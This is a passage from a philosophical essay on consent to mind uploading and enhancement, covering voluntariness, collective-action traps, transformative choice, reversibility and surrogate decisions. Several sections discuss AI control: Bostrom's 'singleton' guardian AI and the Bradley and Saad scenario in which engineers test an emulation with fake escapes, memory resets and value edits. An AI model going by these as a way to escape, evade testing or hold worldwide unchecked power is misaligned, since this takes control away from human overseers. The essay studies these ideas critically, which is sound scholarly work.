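On one view Chen is unlucky but free. The employers may hire whom they like, and the uploading firm has only made him an offer. Robert Nozick, who gave this view its best-known form, held that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act that way. Nobody has violated Chen's rights, so by his account Chen chose voluntarily. Critics find this circular when libertarians use it to defend free markets, because libertarians have to assume that market exchanges are rightful before they can call them voluntary.

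Serena Olsaretti criticized Nozick's definition and developed her own in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998). On her account, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Ben Colburn repeats her two examples in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008). Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her choice is non-voluntary. Wendy lives in a city with a fence she can't cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

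Chen is like Daisy. A colleague who would have uploaded even with plenty of job offers is more like Wendy, although he faces the same employers. An AI therefore can't judge anyone's consent from the job market alone and has to find out why each person agreed.

Colburn adds that false beliefs can make a choice non-voluntary. A bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded acts non-voluntarily even if the gun is empty. If Chen wrongly believes that no employer will take him, the AI could help just by telling him about employers that would.

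Colburn counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would harm a person so seriously that nobody could reasonably expect them to bear it. A much better offer doesn't make the alternative unacceptable. If Chen could refuse and live on a modest pension, he would be uploading voluntarily, even if uploading paid ten times as much. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepts the point about beliefs but argues that the moral character of the alternatives should count as well as the harm.

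The threshold is harder to apply when the harm is some way off. Colburn thinks a heavy drinker who quits drinking to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. By similar reasoning, Chen might be acting voluntarily today if he has two years' savings, and non-voluntarily once he has spent them. That seems too lenient, since he can already see the harm coming.

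Medical researchers have a similar dispute about poor people who join trials because they can't get treatment any other way. *The ‘empty choice’* discusses the social scientist Jill Fisher's term for this, "structural coercion", which doesn't require anyone to make a threat. By contrast, *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* argues that people can choose voluntarily in unwelcome circumstances, and that practically all agreements come with conditions. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Fisher's idea doesn't imply that the participants lack understanding or autonomy. Her criticism is of the society that left them with so few options.

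### Rejecting Chen's consent would not help him

If the AI decides that Chen's agreement doesn't count and stops the upload, he keeps his body but still has no job. In *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, Peter Bornschein (2022) raises this problem for contracts. If courts refused to enforce any contract that people made because they had no acceptable alternative, very poor people could hardly make binding agreements and would find it harder to escape poverty.

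Bornschein also defends the libertarian view that being in need is not the same as being interfered with. On this view, letting someone starve, however bad, does not interfere with them, but taxing other people to feed them interferes with those people. One can accept his point about contracts without accepting this view. If Chen's choice is non-voluntary, the AI has a reason to improve what happens to him if he refuses, and it should do that before it considers taking away the option to upload.

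Whether anyone has wronged Chen is a separate question. Olsaretti and her critic Bornschein discuss a traveller lost in the desert who meets a guide. The traveller has no alternative, but a guide who simply offers to lead her out does nothing unjust. Olsaretti thinks the guide would act unjustly by demanding ten years of work at subsistence wages, because the guide chose those terms. Bornschein doubts this, because being lost forces the traveller to accept, and the guide didn't cause that. A firm that charges Chen an ordinary price resembles the first guide, and one that demands ten years of his labour as an upload resembles the second. The employers differ from both guides because their hiring decisions, each of them minor, put him in the traveller's position.

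### A game in which everyone chooses to lose

Suppose Chen and his colleague Farah can each take an enhancement that makes them work faster. The invented numbers below measure how well each person's life goes overall.

| | Farah refuses | Farah enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Chen refuses** | 10 each | Chen 4, Farah 12 |
| **Chen enhances** | Chen 12, Farah 4 | 8 each |

Chen does better by enhancing whether Farah refuses (12 rather than 10) or enhances (8 rather than 4). Farah can reason in the same way, so both enhance and get 8 each, though each would have got 10 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

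It also works with a large population. Let k be the share of other people who have enhanced, and assume that the payoffs change evenly as k rises from 0 to 1. Then:

- someone who refuses gets 10 − 6k;
- someone who enhances gets 12 − 4k;
- the advantage of enhancing is 2 + 2k.

The pressure to enhance doubles, from 2 points to 4, as the practice spreads. When the first person enhances, they gain 2 points and everyone else loses 6 points in total.

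Each person agreed to enhance given what others were doing, but nobody asked them whether everyone should. An AI that checked each agreement separately would find nothing wrong, because everyone understood the enhancement and had a good reason to take it.

If life were worth 15 when everybody enhanced, people would make the same choices but end up better off, as they arguably did when most people learned to read. Someone who refused alone might still get only 4. Chen's hardship therefore doesn't show that society has made a mistake, and a society could make this mistake without leaving anyone destitute. To tell the cases apart, an AI would need to know both whether people went along with the change and what they think of it as a whole.

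### What students would pay to quit together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured both things for social media in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They describe the experiment for policymakers in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other people carried on as usual. The students knew that the researchers would later pick a random sum and make a real offer only to people whose answers implied they would accept it, so anyone who exaggerated their price could miss a deal they wanted. The researchers then asked about deactivating if other participants at their university also got offers, and about a deactivation that covered every participant there.

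| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users quit alone | They want $55 | They want $47 |
| Users quit while some others do too | They want $39 | They want $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits: users' answers | They would pay $24 | They would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part quits: non-users' answers included | They would pay $43 | They would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out. The researchers also asked about a maps app, where being left out shouldn't matter, and only 5% of students preferred a world without it.

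Users disagreed more than the averages show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for a collective deactivation, but many others wanted to keep the platforms. The answers also depended on the question, as only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok.

The college students' choice was very different from Chen's. They gave up an app for a month, feared missing gossip, and could reinstall it. The study can't show whether people would regret mass uploading, but it does show that a large group can freely choose something, pay to keep it, and still wish that nobody had it. An AI shouldn't treat many people choosing to upload as evidence that they approve of what is happening to their society.

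Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in such a market can attract users by making life worse for non-users. TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, for example, and X hides full threads. An uploading firm could pay employers to hold meetings at a speed that only uploads can follow.

### Competition without force

In the game, people can at least still regret the result. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could remove that ability too. In his first scenario, uploads start to hire specialised software for parts of their own thinking, such as arithmetic, then language, then personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, so they lose ground to the rest. Eventually the economy might consist of very intelligent systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom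 objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thinks conscious machines could matter just as much.

In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull work. Jokes, friendship, music and games disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

This could happen even if no individual ever changed. Suppose that 1% of uploads care only about work and can afford to double their numbers every month by copying themselves, while the other 99% enjoy their lives and double every two months. The workers become the majority after 14 months and make up about 98% of the population after two years. The consent test is meant to detect changes that people did not choose, but here nobody was pressured, and people copied themselves only because they wanted to.

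The people who enjoy life might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in comfort as a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom would still consider the second outcome a disastrous waste. Carlsmith takes much the same view of the case in which paperclip lovers outwork everyone else.

Bostrom argues that past progress gives little reason to expect evolution to keep producing things people value, but he doesn't predict either scenario. Nobody knows whether minds like ours will be competitive once minds can be copied and taken apart, but if they aren't, consent at each step won't preserve them.

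### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that exists even if nobody uploads. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These people can strike, refuse orders or stop cooperating. If AI takes over most of the work, institutions can ignore people with far fewer consequences, even if elections continue.

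They draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue. Such a state depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position.

This makes Chen's position worse in two ways. Today he and his colleagues could go on strike against the uploads-only policy, but a strike achieves nothing once employers don't need them. Uploading also may not save his job for long, because employers who prefer uploads to humans might prefer a cheaper AI to either, so he could give up his body for only a few more years of work.

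Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out of AI to become harder, much as it is now hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer. In the worst case, AI businesses outbid humans for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like this describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that slows things down, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes. The response to social media gives his view some support. Australia has banned accounts for children under 16, and by early 2026 most American states restricted phones in schools.

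Resistance makes the future less predictable, though not necessarily safer. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. If they are right that people lose leverage as AI takes over their work, resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people, and remedies for Chen would also have to come early.

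### A livelihood and a place to live

The most direct remedy is to compensate people who refuse. Suppose the law in the game guarantees them a life worth at least 6. If 6 is acceptable, someone who now enhances for a life worth 8 does so voluntarily by Colburn's standard, which repairs their consent. But everyone still prefers 8 to 6, so everyone still enhances and ends up worse off than at the start.

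To change the outcome, the payment has to cover the whole advantage of enhancing, which rises from 2 points at the start to 4 at the end. A fixed payment of 3 would be enough while fewer than half of people had enhanced, but too little afterwards. An early promise of payment could cost almost nothing, because if people believed it, few would enhance and refusers would need little support.

The people who lose freedom are the taxpayers, who can't keep all they earn, and Bornschein considers this coercion. He allows that Olsaretti could reply that people may pay willingly, out of a sense of justice, but says the state wouldn't need penalties if they did. Most people would probably still think it worse for Chen to lose his body than for an upload to lose some income. That is a judgement about which freedoms matter more, which a rule requiring only consent doesn't provide.

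Bostrom warns that a guaranteed income for every upload would bankrupt any government that also let uploads copy themselves without limit. A guarantee for people who stay biological is more affordable, since they reproduce slowly, but it would still make them dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution solves the economic problem by relying on the government to stay benevolent just when it stops needing its citizens.

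Reserving territory for refusers would protect them from rising prices for land and food, and let them work for one another at a human pace. It would restrict outsiders who want the land, and residents too if anyone who chose enhancement had to leave. It might also leave refusers with little influence elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce remarkable art but are marginal within the states around them. Somebody would also have to defend the border against richer and faster neighbours.

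### Deciding together how fast to go

Everybody in the game would vote to ban the enhancement, because a ban gives each player 10 rather than 8. In a real population, Ana would vote against the ban and have to wait. The ban would restrict her to spare Chen a choice he never wanted, and she could fairly complain that the majority was deciding what happens to her body.

A conditional pledge avoids this. Each person promises to refuse enhancement only as long as everyone else does. Nobody loses anything by signing, and the pledge binds only the people who sign. It works well for two colleagues, but among eight billion people somebody will always enhance. If the pledge tolerates a few exceptions, everyone would like to be an exception and get 12. Some of the social media researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to spend time offline together, though they say it is unclear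 whether many people will adopt such schemes.

Slowing the pace of uploading is easier to defend than banning it. If a society capped the number of uploads each year, Ana would have to wait but could still upload, and Chen's trade would have longer to adapt. People who are dying would lose the most by waiting, so a fair scheme would probably let them upload first.

### Limits on competition

A government could also let people upload but limit what they gain by it. It could forbid employers to reject someone for being biological, or cap uploads' working hours. These rules restrict employers and ambitious uploads and raise prices for customers, but Ana can still upload, and Chen can refuse and still work.

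For his own scenarios, Bostrom prefers taxes to bans. Taxing the replacement of parts of one's mind with hired software, and subsidizing minds that can enjoy their lives, would let people use the software where it helped most. He doesn't think individuals would protect such minds well enough on their own, because each might want them to exist in the far future but leave others to pay for it.

All these limits fail if competitors ignore them. A country that protects people who refuse to change will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least say. They therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement.

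Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process permanently. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could tolerate a wide variety of lives because it would have no rivals to keep up with. But he admits that a singleton raises the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. A guardian AI strong enough to hold back competition everywhere would itself be a singleton, and someone who disagreed with its limits could not move to a country without them.

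## What can people consent to if the change cannot be undone?

Slowing the pace of uploading would give Ana more time to think, but she may not be able to work out what she most needs to know, which is what being an upload is like. She can't try it before the scanner destroys her brain, and if she dislikes it afterwards she will have no body to return to.

### What Ana can't forecast

The usual way to make a big decision is to list the possible outcomes, estimate how good and how likely each is, and choose the option with the highest expected value. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that this method fails for some of the most important choices people make. Her main example is a couple deciding whether to have a first child. They try to imagine life as parents, but nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.

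Paul compares them to Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves and sees something red. Until then, she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, so she has no basis for putting a value on the experience.

A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and changes the values by which she would judge it. Uploading would almost certainly qualify. If Ana says yes because she pictures herself happy on the firm's computers, or no because she pictures herself miserable, Paul would say that her choice is not rational. Either forecast would be right only by luck.

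More cautious decision rules don't help. Maximin, for example, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but Ana would still have to know how bad the worst outcome was. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as the two possibilities without knowing how delicious or how disgusting it could be.

Ana could ask people who have already uploaded. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it and say it is wonderful, but they now judge by what vampires like.

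Many philosophers think Paul asks for too much. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a new experience usually resembles some old ones, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how much a person would like the new one. In their mystery box example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks inside the box has a good experience but can't describe it, and it seems perfectly rational to look.

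Paul replies that someone who looks for this reason is relying on other people's valuations, when a choice about who to become should rest on her own. That is a reasonable ideal, but an AI checking Ana's consent could accept a decision that fell short of it. The box is also a poor model of uploading because an upload's report comes from a mind that the procedure may have altered. People presumably leave the box with their tastes unchanged, so their reports are good evidence for someone with similar tastes.

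Paul suggests that people should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Ana could sincerely say yes without predicting anything, but she would have to survive the procedure to make that discovery.

### Working towards a value

Paul's examples focus on a single moment of decision. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people often approach a new value gradually, and can do so rationally. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she recalls starting a doctorate in Classics in her early twenties. If asked what she hoped to get from it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She began to see what was valuable about Classics only through the work itself, which included translating thousands of pages and learning Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

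Callard calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. For example, she gave up vegetarianism because she wanted to be a good guest when her relatives in Hungary served her meat. She knew beforehand what she would gain from that change, but she didn't know what she would gain from becoming a classicist.

It is hard to explain how anyone could aspire to a new value. If the value follows from a person's old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about, but if it doesn't, it looks like something that happened to her rather than something she did. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, answers that the standard for success comes from the person the aspirant is trying to become. The aspirant's reasons are "proleptic", meaning that one side of them appeals to her now and she will fully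 see the other only later.

This fits the Ana who changes in stages well. She might get the hearing implant because bats interest her, and after a year care about sound in a way she couldn't have explained before. It fits the Ana who goes straight to the scanner less well, because she can't practise being an upload. Callard, who describes her career as a classicist as brief and doomed, could leave it when it didn't work out. An aspirant who can't leave can't act on the discovery that she was wrong.

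Callard's account could also be abused. If the later self sets the standard, a technician who edits Ana overnight might claim that the contented woman who wakes up is the one to judge the edit. Callard would reject this because an aspirant has to do the work herself, and teachers or parents may only help. A guardian AI would have to judge when an adviser or an implant had stopped helping Ana and started doing the work for her.

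### A committee of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) keeps the usual method of weighing outcomes but asks whose values it should use. He writes that he had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He suspected that becoming a parent would change his values, so that he might come to love a life he didn't currently want.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) summarises a proposal to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them until the next one takes over. It owes future selves some weight because they will live with the results, and it may owe past selves some weight for the sacrifices they made. It may also give its own values a little extra weight.

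Suppose the present Ana rates life as an upload at −20, the uploaded Ana would rate it at +10, and both would rate staying biological at 0. If the two selves count equally, uploading scores −5 and she should refuse. If the present Ana gets a quarter of the weight, it scores +2.5 and she should accept. Pettigrew doesn't claim that reason fixes the weights exactly, so both decisions could be rational.

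Uploading makes the weights matter much more. If Ana has lived for 40 years and her upload will live for 1,000, weighting every year equally gives the uploaded selves about 96% of the total weight. Almost any change that produced long-lived, contented people would then pass, so an AI could again create the approval it needed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports Paul's two objections to Pettigrew's method. The method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. It also assumes that a score of 10 from one self means the same as a 10 from another, which is hard to establish when one of those selves doesn't exist yet.

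One of Pettigrew's cases shows why later approval can't be enough. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love that child and prefer having them to having any other. Yet hardly anyone would tell her that this is a good reason to conceive now.

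### The value of a way back

None of these philosophers can tell Ana how uploading will turn out, but she would need to know much less if she could reverse it. Imagine a change that is worth +10 if it goes well, with probability 0.6, and −20 if it goes badly, with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

On these figures she should refuse. If she can undo a bad result at a total loss of 3, counting the unpleasant months and the cost of returning, the sum becomes:

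0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−3) = +4.8

Being able to go back adds 6.8 points, enough to turn a bad bet into a good one. It also weakens Paul's objection. Ana can't know how bad the worst life as an upload would be, but she may be able to estimate how bad it would be to try something for a few months and then stop.

The changed person decides whether to reverse the change, and the change may have altered her judgement. An implant that made Ana passive would also make her less likely to complain about it. If q is the chance that she chooses to reverse the change after a bad result, the expected value is −2 + 6.8q.

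| Chance of going back after a bad result | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.0 |
| 25% | −0.3 |
| 50% | +1.4 |
| 75% | +3.1 |
| 100% | +4.8 |

The change is worth trying only if q is above about 29%. An ordinary side effect, such as constant headaches, would leave q close to 100%. But if the harm were that Ana no longer cared about something, q could fall almost to zero, and those are the cases in which the original Ana would most want to be rescued. She might also go back from a good result because the first month was hard. Every 10% chance of that mistake lowers the expected value of trying the change by about 0.8 points.

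A result counts as bad in the calculation if it is bad by the standards Ana has now. If the changed Ana is content with that result, she will think there is nothing to undo, so she won't see leaving the way back unused as a failure.

### What happens when doctors can switch it off

Some people already live with a change to the brain that doctors can adjust and turn on or off. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses, most often to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease.

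In a study published in 2006, Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 Parkinson's patients for up to two years after surgery for deep brain stimulation. The patients moved much better and their cognitive test scores hardly changed, but many had trouble adjusting. Seventeen of 24 couples had conflict, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation returned to work. One patient felt like a machine and no longer recognised himself. In a smaller study by Lewis and colleagues from 2015, about a fifth of patients thought their personality had changed, while over two-fifths of carers thought the patient's personality had changed. If the carers were right, some patients had changed without noticing.

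These findings are disputed. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed the literature in 2018 and concluded that ethicists had built a large debate about changed personalities on very little first-hand research, often citing the same few cases. Other causes are hard to exclude. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood, and doctors usually reduce patients' medication after the operation, which can leave them apathetic. A marriage may also suffer when someone who has needed care for ten years suddenly no longer needs it. The evidence shows that some patients feel changed, but not how often stimulation is the cause.

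A Dutch case that Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 is more useful here than the averages. A 62-year-old man could move about when his stimulator was on, but he was manic and ran up debts. When it was off, he was bedridden, but his doctors judged him able to make decisions. They found no setting that let him move about without mania. They asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

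The device had changed the patient whose judgment the doctors needed, so they returned him to his earlier state before they asked him. This worked because they could switch the device off for a while without destroying anything, and because he remembered both conditions. Ana's firm could not temporarily reverse her change without destroying something, or enable her to remember both conditions.

### An implant taken out against its owner's wishes

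Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant in 2010. It recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time. She came to feel that she and the device had become one. Then its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money and told people in the trial to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and were ready to remortgage their house, but they failed and surgeons removed it.

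She later described a lasting loss of safety and confidence. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook discussed her case in 2023 and asked whether removing such a device without the person's free agreement could violate her human rights. There may be good medical reasons to remove an implant that nobody will maintain, since it could fail or cause an infection, but doctors should present those reasons to the patient, who may still refuse.

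From the company's point of view, surgeons had restored Leggett to her original condition, but to her it was a new and unwelcome change. An AI that treated the unmodified person as the default might therefore harm people by "restoring" them, in which case the loss of 3 in the calculation above would be wrong. Returning someone to an earlier state requires her consent as much as the original change did. Even if a trial participant agrees at the start to give the device back, she does so before she knows what living with it is like.

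Her case also shows that a way back, or a way to stay, depends on somebody paying for it. A firm that promises Ana she can reverse a change in twenty years must still exist then, or put the money somewhere safe beforehand.

### Binding a later self

Ana could try to plan for her changed judgement. In 2026, she might sign an instruction for the AI to reverse her implant if she later stopped caring about her sister, whatever she said then.

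Psychiatrists have some experience with such instructions. A woman with bipolar disorder can write, while she is well, that doctors should admit and treat her during a manic episode even if she objects. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. The Netherlands has had a legal procedure for it since 2008. In a UK survey by Gergel and colleagues, published in 2021, 82% of 565 respondents with bipolar disorder supported the idea, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

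These commitments have features that Ana's lacks. The woman has usually been manic before, so Paul's problem hardly arises: she knows what the episode will be like and what she regretted after the last one. Doctors can check whether she shows the signs she described. She also expects to recover within weeks or months, and can then tear up the instruction if she thinks they treated her badly. (In dementia nobody expects a recovery, which makes advance instructions much more controversial.)

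Ana doesn't know what she will be like after the change. The later Ana may not be ill, and she may have thought carefully for years and come to love different people. In Pettigrew's milder example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to charity after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision once he has made it. He approves of the plan now but expects that he will later want his children to have the money. By committing now, he would override a later self who disagrees with him but isn't confused.

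An AI could reasonably honour a commitment that covers a short period and a recognisable loss of judgement, if the person herself reviews it afterwards. It should be much more reluctant to enforce one against somebody who reasons well and has merely changed her mind. At most, it might make her wait a month and read what she wrote in 2026 before it cancels the commitment.

### Selling oneself into slavery

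Some changes leave no later self who could object. John Stuart Mill considered a simple version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally let adults make their own mistakes, but he agreed with the law that a contract to sell oneself into slavery was void.

Mill argues for leaving people alone because a man's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable, and the best way to provide for his good is to let him pursue it. If he sells himself into slavery, he gives up all future use of that freedom in a single act. The sale defeats the purpose that justified letting him choose, so Mill concludes that nobody can claim a right to be "free not to be free".

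He knew that this reasoning could go too far, since every job and marriage limits later choices. He accepted such limits as part of life, but thought people should be able to get out of almost any commitment that wasn't about money.

Joel Feinberg, a later liberal philosopher, thought a person might in principle make such a contract autonomously. In his 1971 essay "Legal Paternalism", he suggested that the state could still refuse to honour it, because it would be hard to check that the person really meant it and a mistake would be terrible. That reasoning also applies to a guardian AI, which might have to check a billion such agreements in a world full of persuasive machines.

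Mill's argument applies to a merger in which Ana promises to obey a group mind forever. The AI can let her join but treat the promise as void, as Mill wanted the courts to do, and help her leave whenever she asks.

This remedy doesn't work for the islanders who knowingly take the drug that leaves them unable to object. They will never ask to leave, so an AI that waits for a request could only intervene if it stopped waiting and acted before they take the drug. Mill's argument, like Sandberg's limit based on autonomy, supports stopping them, because the drug would leave them alive under other people's power. Death also ends a person's choices, but it leaves nobody to be ruled. Someone could therefore forbid the drug and still let Ana accept the risk that uploading will kill her.

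### Whoever runs the hardware

If Ana survives uploading, she may still have agreed to something close to Mill's contract. Her mind will run on the firm's computers.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma who belongs to a company that wants a safe and useful worker. When she makes a choice the company's engineers dislike, they erase her memory of it, adjust her and test her again. They let her think she has escaped, to see what she does. They return her to earlier states in which she worked better, and find that she handles office tasks best when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday. They also change her values until she holds them deeply and they feel like her own, and give her a strong dislike of reflecting on them.

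Bradley and Saad tell this story to show how people could mistreat AI systems while trying to make them safe. They don't predict that a typical emulation will suffer all of it. Emma is a blend of thousands of people's scans rather than one person's upload, but the same tools would work on Ana. If she refused an update on Monday, the firm could restore Sunday's copy and ask again in different words. Bruno's adviser had to deal with a man who remembered saying no, but Ana might experience 200 requests as one. The firm could also pause her for a year, and she would notice only if somebody told her the date.

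In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley expects that thought police and mind control would be far more effective for dictators in a virtual world. A commenter adds that whoever is in charge could power troublemakers down. Dearnaley proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. This would protect Ana from the firm, but she would then depend on the AI in the same way.

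For Ana to keep directing her own life, she would need at least the following:

- Nobody may edit, reset, copy or pause her without her agreement, except under rules she accepted and can challenge.
- Someone independent of the firm keeps a record of every edit, pause and restored backup, and she can read it.
- She can move to another operator and take her memories with her.
- She has a secure claim to enough computing power to go on thinking at a reasonable speed.
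- People outside the system can talk to her privately and go to court for her if she disappears.

A promise from the firm isn't enough to provide all this. Encryption might hide Ana's thoughts from the staff, but they could still cut the power. She would be safer if several operators in different countries each held a backup and none could change her alone. But each extra backup is another copy a thief could steal and run. An AI checking on her would need the outside record as well as her answers, because an edited Ana might sincerely report that nobody had changed her.

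### Trials, stages and spare originals

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people facing a transformative choice should aim to be reasonable, even if they can't be rational in the usual sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, she advised easing into the change and keeping a way out. For example, a couple can live together before they marry.

A trial period would suit an implant or a loose merger. The trial could end with an automatic return, so that the decision isn't left to the changed Ana. She would use the implant for six months, the doctors would switch it off, and after another month she would decide, remembering life both with and without it. An advance commitment makes sense here because it is short and she gets to review it. She must still remember the trial after the return, or she will know no more than she did at the start. The trial also has to be short,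 since someone who has reorganised her life around an implant, as Leggett did, may find losing it worse than never having had it.

Staged changes let Ana learn as she goes and make it easier to see which step caused a problem. They also risk drift over many steps, so the AI should ask her from time to time about the total change since she began. Small steps are reversible only if each one preserves something to return to. If technicians discard her neurons as they replace them, stopping at 60% saves the remaining 40% but doesn't restore the neurons already discarded.

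Preserving the original person protects them against a bad result, but it doesn't make the change reversible for the upload. Suppose technicians could scan Ana without harming her, and kept her asleep for a year while the upload tried its new life. If the upload were unhappy, it could ask them to wake her, but it would still have to go on living or die. If it were happy, two people would have a claim to her name and her house. Dearnaley would give them one vote to share, which doesn't settle whether either may switch the other off.

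A stored scan has the same problem, which gets worse as the scan ages. If Ana were restored after a week, she would lose a week of memories. Restoring her after thirty years would replace her with someone who had never met the friends she had made since the scan. The loss, set at 3 in the calculation, could then easily become larger than the harm the restoration was meant to repair.

An AI could therefore ask for a real trial whenever one is possible, and for nondestructive scanning if anyone invents it. For destructive uploading, it can only make sure Ana knows the procedure cannot be undone and will have real power over what happens to her afterwards.

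## Who decides for people who cannot consent?

Under a rule that requires each person's own consent, an AI must leave four-year-old Mina as she is.

A large part of humanity is in a similar position. Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, tabulates United Nations estimates that 2,413 million of the world's 8,162 million people, just under 30%, were under 18 in 2024. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026) adds 57 million people living with dementia in 2021 and nearly 10 million new cases every year. Not all of these people lack the ability to consent, since many sixteen-year-olds and many people in the early stages of dementia can make serious medical decisions. But children under ten alone number about 1.3 billion, roughly one person in six.

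### What doctors do instead

Law and medicine have several substitutes for a patient's consent. Suppose a car hits Oskar, who is fifty. His brain is swelling, no surgeon can help, and he will die within hours without waking. The firm could upload him before he dies.

Doctors would start with Oskar's earlier wishes. If he once signed a statement refusing to be uploaded, the AI should let him die. If he signed one asking for it, that comes close to ordinary consent. Most people will have signed neither, and Mina has never had a considered wish about uploading.

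Next, doctors ask what Oskar would have chosen. They usually ask his family, who may not know. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives correctly guessed which treatments a patient would want 68% of the time. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed using a language model trained on the patient's own writing instead. It might guess better than Oskar's wife, but it would have little evidence to use if he never wrote about anything like uploading. Mina's values have hardly formed, so there may be no right answer to guess.

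Doctors can also ask what would be best for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* says that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, ratified by most countries but not the United States, makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration". Agar's 20% chance that uploading is death was a serious threat to Ana, who had decades to lose, but Oskar would lose only a few unconscious hours. Uploading is therefore in his interests unless an upload's life could be worse than death, as the emulation Emma's arguably is. For a healthy four-year-old, the same risk is far too high. These verdicts seem sensible, but the AI reaches them by judging which lives are good, so it is using an end-state test.

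Children who can't consent can still assent, which means agreeing as far as they understand. Many American hospitals start asking for assent at about seven. At four, Mina's refusal might deserve more weight than her agreement, which would mean little. Researchers often treat a child's refusal as final when a study offers her no medical benefit, and an AI could treat Mina's refusal of an enhancement the same way.

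In an emergency, doctors operate on unconscious strangers because nearly everyone would want them to. People disagree much more about uploading. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people in Oskar's position would want it. An AI that uploads all of them acts against the wishes of 40, while one that uploads none lets 60 people die who would have wanted this chance to live. This favours uploading to some extent, because an upload who hates the result could ask the AI to switch it off, while death can't be undone. But that argument won't satisfy someone who believes that the upload would be a stranger using his name.

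The firm's procedure begins by preserving the brain, so the AI could have the technicians preserve Oskar's and stop there. It would then have years to look for old letters and talk to his friends. It could never ask Oskar himself without starting the upload.

### Keeping Mina's options open

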